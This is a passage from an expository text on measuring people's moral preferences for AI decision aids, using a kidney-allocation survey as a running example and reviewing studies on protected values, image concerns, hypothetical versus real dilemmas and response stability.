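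Neither column explains why people refuse to suffer for a stranger's profit, or why they protect strangers from pain when there is money to gain but not when there is money to lose. To test whether preferences attach to acts, a researcher would keep the respondent an onlooker and change what she has to do. In one version, patients A and B are both waiting for a kidney and she chooses who gets it. In the other, the hospital has already promised the kidney to A, and she can give it to B instead. The possible outcomes are the same and she has no stake in either version, so if she chooses B in the first and A in the second, neither her standpoint nor the weight she puts on her own interests can explain the difference.

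## Do people trade moral considerations at a fixed rate?

A weighted sum assumes that a respondent trades any two features at a fixed rate. In the invented kidney example, one dependent was worth 15 weekly work hours. Fixed rates seem natural for a shopper comparing price with quality, but they fit less well when a respondent puts one consideration before all the others.

### Putting crimes first

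Suppose a respondent always gives a kidney to whichever of two patients has committed fewer serious crimes, and considers how many years of life each would gain only if they have committed the same number. Economists call this a lexical ranking because it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

If the patients in the survey differ by up to 25 years of life gained, a weighted sum can reproduce her choices only if one crime outweighs the largest possible difference. With c as the weight on a crime and w as the weight on a year of life:

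c > 25w

One crime must therefore count for more than 25 years of life. The respondent would reject that rate if the researcher showed it to her. She has never compared a crime with 26 years of somebody's life, because she thinks the crimes settle the matter before she needs to consider the years.

The figure of 25 comes from the questionnaire rather than from her preferences. If the patients had differed by at most 10 years, any rate above 10 would have fitted her answers. This matters when a hospital applies the weights to other patients. Suppose the researcher settles on a rate of 26, and the hospital must choose between a man with no crimes who would gain 5 years and a woman with one crime who would gain 40. The respondent would choose the man, but the weighted sum favours the woman because her 35 extra years exceed the 26 that one crime counts for.

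The weights grow quickly as features are added. Suppose the respondent looks at waiting time third, and patients differ by up to 10 years on the list. If a year of waiting has a weight of 1, a year of life needs a weight above 10, say 11. A crime then has to outweigh 25 years of life plus 10 years of waiting, so its weight must exceed 25 × 11 + 10 = 285. The model therefore implies that one crime outweighs 285 years on a waiting list.

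This is a problem only for weighted sums when the feature she puts first comes in whole numbers, as crimes do, because some other utility function will always rank patients as she does. But the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can match her ranking if that feature varies continuously, as exact waiting time does. Each possible waiting time would need its own separate stretch of the number line, to leave room for ranking patients by years of life, and there are more possible waiting times than separate stretches.

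### Things people refuse to trade

The respondent who puts crimes first will still let years of life decide some cases. Other people say that certain things must not be traded for any amount of other goods, and psychologists call such commitments protected values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that these values come from rules about actions, so that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. Someone with a protected value for forests may say that she should not buy shares in a logging company even if her purchase would affect no forest.

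Lim and Baron suggest that people with protected values think in general rules, such as "do not harm the environment". If the rule forbids an act, the amount of harm may not matter much, and people with a protected value for forests do tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. In the five studies in *Protected Values*, people who refused to trade were more likely to ignore quantity, to feel angry about the trade-off and to deny that it was necessary.

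In a utility function, a protected value has infinite weight. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) explains that this makes people's answers hard to combine. If two residents value a forest at 20 and 50 euros and a third says that no sum is enough, the average is infinite and the third resident decides the matter alone. If a fourth resident places an infinite value on the clinic the money would otherwise fund, the calculation has no defined result. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is coherent.

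A person who refuses to name a price may, like Sagoff's citizen, have understood the question and rejected it. But survey researchers, who call such refusals "protest responses", often treat them as a flaw in the questionnaire and try to fix it by asking whether the respondent would accept a particular sum.

Some people object even to thinking about certain trades. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) call an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. They call a choice between two sacred things, such as two lives, a tragic trade-off. They told participants about a hospital administrator who could save a boy who needed a liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose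 between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

Respondents to the kidney survey face tragic trade-offs, since one patient goes without a kidney no matter whom they choose. That may be why so many people are willing to answer it. But some of the patient features in the survey, particularly the number of hours a patient can work, could make the trade-off taboo.

### Paying to save birds

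If people trade at a fixed rate, they should pay noticeably more to save more lives or animals. William Desvousges and colleagues tested this in the early 1990s by asking how much people would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. On average, they offered $80, $78 and $88. That works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

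Kahneman and Knetsch found a similar pattern in *Valuing Public Goods* (1992). They asked one group what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and another what they would pay for rescue equipment and personnel, which is only one part of preparedness. The two groups offered about the same amount. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction. If people get the same satisfaction from giving $80 whether it helps many birds or few, they have no reason to offer more to help a larger number.

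*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments that gave little support to the explanation that people enjoy a warm glow from taking part. They also gave little support to two rival explanations, that people treat the payment as a contribution or that they set a budget for each kind of cause. The results fit better with the hypothesis that people respond to the type of good and neglect the amount. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) similarly argues that people often judge how important a good is without considering how much of it they would get.

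The economist Richard Carson and other defenders of these surveys blame the design of the bird study. Its questionnaire also described the share of the bird population at risk as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". To respondents who paid attention to the percentages, all three problems would have seemed small and roughly the same size. In a 1997 review, Carson found that people offered more for a larger good in most of the surveys that tested for this.

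This is a good defence against the claim that people ignore numbers altogether, but a weaker defence of a fixed rate, because most of those tests check only whether people offer more money for larger numbers. If people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000, a test with enough participants would detect the increase, but the amount offered per bird would still have fallen by more than 98%.

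In both studies, each respondent saw only one amount, and $80 for 2,000 birds is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In the kidney survey, respondents compare two patients. People pay more attention to numbers they can compare directly. In the surveys about self-driving cars, for example, approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of pedestrians saved. So the bird study is a better reason to distrust sums of money than to distrust choices between patients.

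### Protected values under questioning

Respondents may also call a value absolute without having thought of the exceptions. A person may similarly agree that all apples are red before she remembers the green ones. Baron and Leshner tested whether people assert protected values this hastily by asking them to think of benefits that would justify breaking those values.

In one of their online experiments, 63 people said whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species were acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Some of them then tried to imagine such a benefit for half of the acts. Afterwards, they called 34% of those acts unacceptable whatever the benefits, down from 48%. For the other acts, the share stayed about the same, at 46% and 47%.

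Most of the protected answers therefore survived. In an earlier experiment, where respondents could give more qualified answers from the start, the share of protected answers fell only from 57% to 54%, a drop that could be due to chance. When people did think of a justification for a loss, it was usually a gain of the same kind. They would let one species die out to save several others, or sacrifice some lives to save more. Tetlock calls these tragic trade-offs, and accepting them does not show that people would accept money.

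Baron and Leshner also asked only for benefits that would justify an act. They never asked those willing to trade what reasons there might be to refuse, which might have made some of them less willing.

Two other findings are harder to explain if people's values are absolute. When Baron and Leshner made the harm smaller or less probable, fewer people said that nothing could justify it. Most of us treat our own lives this way. A person may say she would never trade her life for money, but she will cross a busy street to collect $1,000. People also coped with conflicts between two protected values. They were asked to imagine being a president who had to cut one of two government programmes they wanted to protect. In about two-thirds of cases, they called neither cut immoral. In 23% of cases, however, they avoided the conflict by saying that such choices can always be avoided.

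Other researchers disagree about how protected values affect people's choices. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured preferences in two ways. With one method, people with protected values paid less attention to quantity, as in earlier studies, but with the other they paid more. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing the same outcomes as gains or losses did not change the choices of people with strong protected values, but clearly changed those of people with few protected values. If people with strong protected values had only been overstating them carelessly, the descriptions would probably have affected their choices more.

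### How many kidneys justify paying for one?

Paying people to donate a kidney is illegal almost everywhere, and opponents often say that it violates human dignity. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) tested whether Americans would accept such payments if they saved enough patients. Each of 2,666 US residents read about one system that would pay donors $30,000 or $100,000, either in cash or in a non-cash form such as tax credits. The money would come from a public agency or from the patient who received the kidney. Respondents chose between this system and the current one five times, as the number of transplants rose from 19,000 a year (about half the need) to 38,000 (all of it).

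Average support rose from 57% to about 70%. That looks like a steady willingness to trade, but individual respondents behaved very differently from the average:

| Answers as the number of transplants rose | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Always in favour of payment | 46% |
| Always opposed | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favour | 18% |
| In favour at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

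Nearly all of the rise in support came from the 18% who switched to supporting payment, partly offset by the few who switched to opposing it. About two-fifths of that 18% switched at the first increase.

Elías and colleagues also calculated something like an exchange rate. Each extra 10 percentage points of the annual need supplied raised support by 2.6 points, while making the patient pay instead of a public agency lowered it by about 15. A system would have to supply about 57 points more of the need to offset that drop. Transplants already meet half the need, so the largest increase in the survey was 50 points, and the rate lies outside the range of the questions, as with the crime that outweighs 25 years. The rate is also an average across people who mostly did not change their answers at all.

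The 21% who always refused may still have a rate. In the utility function that Elías and colleagues use, a respondent's support depends on the value she places on the system itself plus the value she places on the extra transplants. If the system is worth −60 to her and each extra percentage point of the need met is worth 1, she would refuse at every level in the survey but accept a gain of 61 points. Her answers would match those of someone who would refuse any gain. Since no system can meet more than the whole need, the difference would not affect a decision about this policy.

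Some evidence suggests that many of these refusals were about the payment itself. The moral concerns of respondents who always refused barely changed as the number of transplants rose, whereas the concerns of those who switched in favour fell. When offered an extra dollar for allowing a one-dollar donation to a foundation that favours paying donors, only 21.4% of those who always refused agreed, compared with 42.9% of the others. But most of the others turned the dollar down too, so turning it down is weak evidence of a protected value.

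### When a consideration stops counting

A person who is willing to trade one moral consideration against another may not do so at the same rate in every case. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that many moral arguments go wrong by assuming a fixed rate. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If killing seems no worse than letting die in one such pair, they conclude that the distinction never matters. This follows only if the factor makes the same difference everywhere, as it would if moral considerations simply added up.

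Self-defence is one of Kagan's counterexamples. Killing someone usually seems much worse than letting him die. But suppose a man is trying to kill you and there is a deep pit in his path. You could push him in, or keep quiet and let him fall. Both seem permissible, and pushing him does not seem any worse.

Adding fixed values cannot give this result. If killing has a value of −10, letting die −4 and self-defence +10, pushing him scores 0 and keeping quiet scores 6, a gap of 6, the same as without the attack. If self-defence instead multiplies the badness of the act by zero, the gap disappears.

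A defender of sums can keep the weights fixed by redescribing the features, for example by replacing "killing" with "killing someone who is not attacking you". But she may need a new feature for every combination of circumstances, and a survey of 60 questions cannot estimate hundreds of weights. She also has to know which combinations matter before she writes the questions. In the kidney case, a respondent may count obesity against a patient only if she thinks he is responsible for it. If the survey says only that a patient is obese, it will produce a single rate for obesity that the respondent would not apply to a patient whether or not he was responsible.

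### How 20 people chose between patients

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 20 members of the US public to study how people combine such features. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, then chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. The researchers built the first pair around two features that the participant had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which participants had often changed their answers to these pairs.

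Some participants reasoned roughly as if they were computing a weighted sum. One gave a patient three points for his dependents, years of life and normal weight, gave the other patient two points, and said that dependents and years of life mattered more. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that assigning weights came closest to their own. But they could only say which features mattered more, not how much more.

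Half of the participants used cut-offs or other rules that a fixed weight cannot represent. Several considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one explained that losing a parent was terrible whether it happened to one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Two thought that a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

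Participants also ignored small differences. One of them looked first at years of life, and at dependents only if the years were close. This sounds sensible, but it can lead in a circle. Suppose "close" means within five years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

X and Y are close, so Y wins because he has a dependent. Y and Z are also close, so Z wins. But X and Z are eight years apart, so X wins. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to assign Y a higher number than X, Z a higher number than Y, and X a higher number than Z. With only three pairs per participant, Keswani and colleagues could not check whether anyone's choices would actually form this cycle.

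People also take shortcuts in economic choices. Amos Tversky found in 1969 that some people make circular choices between gambles for much the same reason, and a shopper may well ignore a price difference of a few cents. The interview answers that were more distinctive of moral choices concerned what ought to count. Most participants refused to consider work hours, either because the hours seemed medically irrelevant or because they thought it unfair to tie a transplant to productivity. A shopper who ignores a few cents is saving effort and would probably accept a correction, whereas these participants had noticed the work hours and thought it wrong to use them.

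Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their views. One had said that work hours should not matter, then used them in the second pair as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their choices. This may reflect real doubt, but the interviewers may also have encouraged it by deliberately choosing difficult cases and repeatedly asking for reasons.

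Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models do not capture how people make moral decisions. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people describe decision rules that a weighted sum cannot express, but not how common each rule is or whether people follow the rules they describe. A person who says she looks only at years of life may be swayed by a patient's crimes without realising it. To check, researchers need many choices from each person.

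### Building the rules into the model

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used the choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They fitted each person a separate model with two stages. The first stage transforms each feature and the second adds up the results:

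P(A) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature i, such as their numbers of dependents. The function hᵢ turns each value into points, and σ turns the difference in points into a probability, as in the logit model. If every hᵢ is a straight line, this is the familiar weighted sum. But hᵢ can also be a step function, such as one that gives 0 points to a patient with no dependents and 0.9 to a patient with any number. A patient with three dependents then gets the same points as a patient with one, whereas a weight of 0.3 per dependent would put the patient with three ahead by 0.6. The points for one feature can also depend on another, so that dependents count for more if the patient is young.

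Cousins and colleagues first tried the method on five simulated decision-makers with known rules. One gave a point for gaining more years of life, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random error. The two-stage model predicted 89% of the simulated choices on average, compared with 85% for a standard logistic model, and recovered the six-year cut-off.

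With real people, the two-stage model had almost no advantage. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies, and the logistic model predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. Even someone who uses cut-offs will usually favour the patient with more dependents and more years to gain, so a linear model like the logistic one still predicts most of their choices.

The main benefit of the two-stage model is that it is easier to interpret. In the model fitted to one participant's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The logistic model missed both patterns but still predicted 76% of her choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. A hospital could show her the two-stage model's description and ask whether she agrees. But good predictions don't establish that the description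 is correct, since two quite different descriptions predicted her choices about equally well.

The two models are most likely to disagree about patients unlike those in the survey. For these patients, a mismatch between the fitted model and the way a person decides (model misspecification) can do more damage than an average accuracy of 90% suggests. The two-stage model is also misspecified, because it gives each patient a total that does not depend on the patient he is compared with, so it cannot produce the circular choices among X, Y and Z. Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose in circles, but say that their assumptions describe how a person would ideally decide. That is a reasonable aim for a decision aid, because few people would want a hospital to make circular choices for them. But somebody then has to decide which of the three choices to overrule without guidance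 from the respondent.

### Declining to choose

All of these models assume that the respondent picks one of the patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues (2021) ran an online survey about who should receive an organ, and let respondents choose either patient or a coin flip. They then compared several mathematical explanations of why people might be undecided. The simplest is that people choose the coin flip when the two patients' scores are too close. Another is that they choose it when each patient has a strong claim that the other lacks.

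A survey that forces a choice cannot show whether a respondent thinks two patients have equal claims or cannot decide between them. If she cannot decide and picks at random, she will choose each patient about half of the time, and a logit model will give them equal scores. A researcher can test for the difference by letting her decline to choose. Suppose she declines to choose between A and B, and the researcher then adds one year to the life that A would gain. If she had thought the two claims exactly equal, she should now choose A. If she agrees that the extra year makes A's claim stronger but still declines, no utility function can describe her, because it would have to score the original A equal to B, and the improved A higher than the original but no higher than B.

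Her reason for declining also affects what a hospital should do with her answer. If she thinks the patients are equally deserving, she may not mind which of them gets the kidney. If she chose the coin because it gives both patients a fair chance, she prefers a lottery, and a hospital that picked a patient itself would be going against her preference. If she declined because she wanted to know more, as four people in the kidney interviews did, the hospital should find out what else she wanted to know before it asks anyone else.

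## Can a respondent be given a reason to answer truthfully?

Under the BDM rule, a respondent who misstates what a mug is worth to her can lose money. But if she privately thinks a hard worker deserves a kidney more and picks the patient with more dependents because that seems kinder, she loses nothing and may even feel better about herself. She may also choose a coin flip because it makes her look fair. And if she expects a hospital to use the results, she can exaggerate to move the average toward her view.

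Economists use the term "image concern" for the wish to look good to others or to oneself. This wish can distort answers even when lying costs money, and the usual incentives sometimes make the distortion worse.

### Adding image to the utility function

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, model a person who can do some good at a cost to herself:

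U = (v · e − c) · a + μ · v̂(a)

Here a is 1 if she does the good deed and 0 if she does not. The benefit to others is e, v is how much she cares about it, and c is her cost. The last term is her image. An observer who sees what she did forms an estimate v̂ of v, and μ measures how much that estimate matters to her. The observer can be her later self, who remembers what she did but not how she felt at the time.

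If μ is zero, a direct question and a price list both reveal what the good deed is worth to her. If μ is positive, the two methods give different results. Suppose that saving a patient is worth 120 euros to Alice and 60 to Bob, and that observers know half of all people value it as Alice does and half as Bob does.

Suppose first that Bob cares only a little about his image, so each extra euro of concern people attribute to him is worth 10 cents to him. A researcher asks him directly whether he would give up 62 euros to save the patient. Giving costs him 2 euros more than the deed is worth to him. But observers will put his concern at 60 euros if he refuses and at the average of 90 if he gives, as Alice does. The extra 30 euros of attributed concern are worth 3 euros to him, so he gives.

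On a price list with sums from 0 to 200 euros, all equally likely, Bob would have to turn down every sum up to 120 to look like Alice. There is a 30% chance that the researcher draws a sum between 60 and 120, which would lose Bob 30 euros on average, so his expected loss is 9 euros. Looking like Alice is worth only 6 euros to him, so he answers honestly. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect. A list reveals more about a person than a single question does, which makes it more expensive to imitate someone generous.

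Two other effects work in the opposite direction. If Bob turns down every sum up to b, his expected loss is:

loss = P(sum drawn is between 60 and b) × (average sum in that range − 60)

The first factor produces what Bénabou and colleagues call the cheap-talk effect. If Bob claims he would give up 120 euros and the researcher draws 150, he takes the 150 and has looked generous without giving anything up. The second factor produces the cheap-act effect, because Bob gives up only the sum drawn, which is usually less than the one he named. When he has to pay, he gives up 60 euros on average if he named 120, and 100 if he named 200. As he names higher sums, the cheap-talk effect weakens because he is more likely to have to pay, but the average gap between what he names and what he gives up grows.

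Now suppose Bob cares a lot about his image, so that each euro of attributed concern is worth 2 euros to him. If he turns down every sum on the list, he can expect to lose 0.7 × 70 = 49 euros. Being taken for an average person instead of for himself is worth 60 euros to him, so he turns them all down, and so does Alice. If the researcher had asked them directly to give up 190 euros, the model predicts both would have refused, because they would have had to pay the whole sum for certain.

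The model therefore predicts that a price list will produce less giving than a direct question when image concerns are weak, and more when they are strong.

### A life or 100 euros

Bénabou and colleagues tested this with 697 participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Each could take money or have the researchers donate 350 euros to a charity in India, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients. The researchers estimated that this would save one life on average. About half made a single choice between the donation and 100 euros. The others filled in a price list, choosing between the donation and each of 21 sums from 0 to 200 euros.

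In the low-visibility groups, another participant, who knew nothing about the choices, handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. In the high-visibility groups, participants knew that they would have to read their choices aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how prosocial they were. The following percentages chose the donation over 100 euros:

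| | Direct question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| High visibility | 62.5% | 71.9% |

The order reverses, as the model predicts. However, the p-values for the two differences between methods are 0.065 and 0.070, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Bénabou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The evidence that an audience affects the two methods differently is stronger. High visibility raised donations by about 24 percentage points on the price list and by less than 4 with the direct question, and the difference between those increases is significant at the 1% level.

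A price list might also change answers for reasons unrelated to image. People may be drawn to the middle of a list or find it harder to understand than a single question. The two methods can disagree even about household goods, as they did for the water filters in Ghana. Bénabou and colleagues therefore gave another 366 people the same kind of choice, but replaced the donation with a 35-euro voucher for the university's shop and divided the sums of money by ten. Choosing the voucher would not make anyone look kinder. When asked directly, 25.3% chose it over 10 euros, compared with 29.8% on the price list, and the difference was not statistically significant.

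This control makes it less likely that the list itself lowered donations in the low-visibility group. It is less informative about the high-visibility group, where donations rose by 9 points, because the standard error suggests that the list could plausibly have changed voucher choices by anything from a 5-point drop to a 14-point rise. But a general effect of price lists would have to reduce donations in private and increase them in front of a committee, which is hard to explain without image concerns.

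### Refusing every price

On the price list, 26.4% of the low-visibility group refused even 200 euros. These people behaved as if no sum could persuade them to let the patient die, as someone with a protected value would. Bénabou and colleagues call such behaviour "observationally deontological", because it looks like obedience to an absolute duty whether or not it is.

Some of the participants who refused every offer might have changed their answer if the offers had gone higher, as might some of the respondents who always opposed paying kidney donors. The charity would also receive 350 euros, more than any sum on the list, so someone who valued a euro for the patients as much as a euro for herself would have refused every offer.

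In the high-visibility group, the share who refused every sum rose to 43.8%. The patients and the sums had not changed, so the extra refusals probably came from people who wanted to impress the committee. Bénabou and colleagues treat the 26.4% as an upper limit on the share of participants who would truly refuse any sum. That seems right for this choice, though more people might refuse any sum to actively kill someone than to turn down a donation.

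### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their image by avoiding the facts that would make a choice look selfish. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review research that began with an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007. A dictator chose between two options, and the recipient's payoff depended on which of two games they were playing:

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets in game 1 | Recipient gets in game 2 |
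|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew they were in game 1, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more. Other dictators knew only that the two games were equally likely, but they could click a button, at no cost, to find out which one they were in. Only 56% clicked. Of those who did not, 87% chose A.

Anyone who would give up a dollar in game 1 has a reason to click, and a selfish person has no reason to avoid clicking, so the result is hard to explain with a utility function that includes only the two payoffs. Dana and colleagues called the opportunity to avoid the facts "moral wiggle room". Only 32 dictators chose whether to click, but Bénabou and Henkel cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 6,531 participants, in which 40% avoided the information on average.

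Some of the people who avoided the information may just have been inattentive. Exley and Kessler tested this in 2023 by giving the dictator's payoff to a third person, so that the dictator no longer had a selfish choice to hide. Fewer people avoided the information, but many still did. Exley and Kessler concluded that concern for self-image explained only about 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game.

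The kidney survey gives respondents little chance to avoid the facts because it shows both patients' features side by side. Respondents might treat a real patient worse if they could avoid learning about him. But a hospital's decision aid will have the facts, so the hospital needs to know what people choose when they also have them. If the survey includes more details, such as why a patient is obese, it should display them automatically. Bénabou and Henkel report that avoidance almost disappeared in an experiment where people had to actively choose not to learn.

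### Imagined and real victims

People may also answer a hypothetical question differently than they would if someone were really going to be hurt. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) cites a 2012 study in which FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imagined version of it.

Bostyn and colleagues tested a choice in which the participant had nothing to gain. In a laboratory, 192 students each faced two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only imagined the choice. Of these, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked,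 compared with 16% of the students with real mice in front of them who did not press the button.

The students had also answered ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Those who approved more of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined version, but not significantly more likely to press it in the real one. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said their study had been too small to settle the matter.

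The students also only partly believed in the "real" choice. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come. Most had still felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results.

Later studies found a closer link between imagined and real choices. Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes an experiment with human volunteers in which two people would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), an early version of the paper on this experiment, reports 438 participants. According to the abstract of a later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, hypothetical answers moderately predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Some participants gave reasons that the usual dilemmas leave out, such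 as that pain is easier to bear in company than alone.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 payments. The 301 people in his study had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently saved the greater number of people were more likely to save the greater number of payments. Those who had let more people die by doing nothing were also more likely to let more payments be destroyed by doing nothing. The evidence for a similar link was weaker for actively causing the greater loss. It is encouraging that the hypothetical answers had some predictive value years later, although people may take less care over a stranger's dollar than over a stranger's life.

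When imagined and real choices differ, the imagined one may still be truthful, because people do not always do what they think they ought to. Someone who says it would be wrong to hurt a stranger for money, and then does it, may have been telling the truth about her moral opinion. A hospital that wants to know what people think is right might do better to use what she said than what she did. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) make a related point in defence of hypothetical dilemmas. As Bostyn and Roets summarise it, few of us ever face such a decision, but we all judge the people who do.

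This defence works less well for the mouse experiment. The students earned nothing by pressing the button, so greed cannot explain why more of them pressed it when the mice were real. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge a situation they have never experienced, or that they answer hypothetical questions partly to appear virtuous. If the first explanation is right, the real choice is probably a better guide to people's considered opinion.

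### Carrying out one answer

The usual remedy is to pick one decision at random and carry it out. This gives an onlooker a reason to be truthful only if she cares about the result. Let D be how much it matters to her that the patient she prefers gets the kidney, M how much better she would look for choosing the other, and p the chance that her choice takes effect. Ignoring any dislike of lying, she answers truthfully if:

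p · D > M

In a hypothetical survey, p is zero, so even a slight gain in image is enough to change her answer. Many people dislike lying, as the sender-receiver experiments showed, and this may be the main reason to trust such surveys. A small positive p does not help much. In Bonn, the researchers carried out one pair's choices in each session of about 19 people, so each participant had roughly a one-in-ten chance of being selected. Choosing to give up 100 euros therefore cost about 10 euros on average, while everyone in the high-visibility group expected to face the committee. Bénabou and colleagues note that paying only some participants has the same effect as dividing μ by the chance of payment, which here makes image concerns about ten times as strong.

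A random draw works better against exaggeration. If a hospital averages everyone's weights, a respondent who gives each dependent a weight of 0.3 can pull the average up by answering as if it were 3. If the hospital instead draws one respondent at random and follows her choice between two patients, she gains nothing by exaggerating. But few patients would accept an allocation that depended on a randomly chosen stranger's answer.

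No ethics committee would let a researcher give a real kidney to whichever patient a survey respondent picked. Dickinson considers hypothetical questions inevitable for life-and-death trolley dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues used mice because human victims would have to consent, and the dilemma requires an unwilling victim.

The Bonn experiment did involve real lives, but it avoided the ethical problem by giving patients a benefit they would not otherwise have received from the researchers. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had compared hypothetical and real dilemmas before the mouse study. Bostyn and Roets explain that in one of Colman and colleagues' experiments, participants' decisions affected how donated meals were distributed among children.

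A researcher studying kidney allocation could do something similar by letting respondents decide which of two groups of patients receives a real donation for treatment. If the groups differed in age or number of dependents, she could compare these choices with answers to a hypothetical version of the same question. The study would leave nobody worse off. But she could not test every feature this way. For example, few charities would agree to sort their patients by criminal record.

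### Anonymity and questions about other people

Anonymity is easier to provide, even when lives are at stake. On the Bonn price list, it was associated with a drop in donations from 72% to 48%. Answers to the direct question changed much less when respondents had an audience, which is mildly reassuring for pairwise comparisons because they are also direct questions. But an answer that made the respondent look good could cost them 100 euros in Bonn, whereas it costs nothing in the kidney survey.

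Researchers can check how much an audience matters without carrying out anyone's choice. They could tell a random half of the respondents that other people will see their answers, then compare how much weight each half gives to each factor. If that half gives less weight to past crimes but not to years of life, they are probably adjusting their answers about crime to make a good impression.

This check cannot detect what people do to impress themselves. Bénabou and Henkel describe a version of the wiggle-room experiment in which not even the experimenters could identify the participants, and 53% of them still avoided learning how their choice would affect the recipient. A respondent who wants to think of herself as unprejudiced has the same reason to hide a prejudice in an anonymous survey as in a public one.

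Asking respondents what other people would choose might produce more truthful answers, because a respondent can admit that others care about work hours without admitting that she does. It also allows the researcher to reward accurate guesses, as Krupka and Weber did. But this rewards respondents for predicting other people's answers, not for revealing their own views. Suppose 60% of respondents privately think work hours should count, but only 20% say so. A respondent then earns the reward by guessing 20%, which reproduces the flattering answers. If the researcher instead asks what others privately think, she can't check the guesses, because she only knows what people say.

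The two questions may be more useful together. If most respondents ignore work hours in their own answers but predict that most other people would favour the harder worker, the researcher has reason to suspect that they are hiding their own preferences. But they may just have a low opinion of other people, so she should not replace their answers with their predictions.

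## Are moral answers less stable than self-interested ones?

A person can truthfully give opposite answers to the same question on different days. If many people do this, a survey that asks each question once records little more than what they thought that day. If moral preferences are ordinary preferences about other people, moral answers should be about as repeatable as answers about a person's own money or health. To test this, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again.

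### The same patients, over and over

Boerstler and colleagues spread the ten sessions of their kidney survey over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but many dropped out, so the results cover the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the answers. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

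They measured response stability, the share of times a person gives her more common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%.

They designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one of these, patient A would gain 20 years of life instead of 5, had two elderly dependents instead of none, had waited longer and had a healthier weight. Patient B's only advantage was that he could work 40 hours a week instead of 30. In a contested pair, A had one dependent and had waited two years longer, but B would gain 20 years instead of 10 and could work twice as many hours. The second study produced these results:

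| Pair | How all the answers divided | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | Over 99% for one patient | 99.0–99.6% |
| Contested pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

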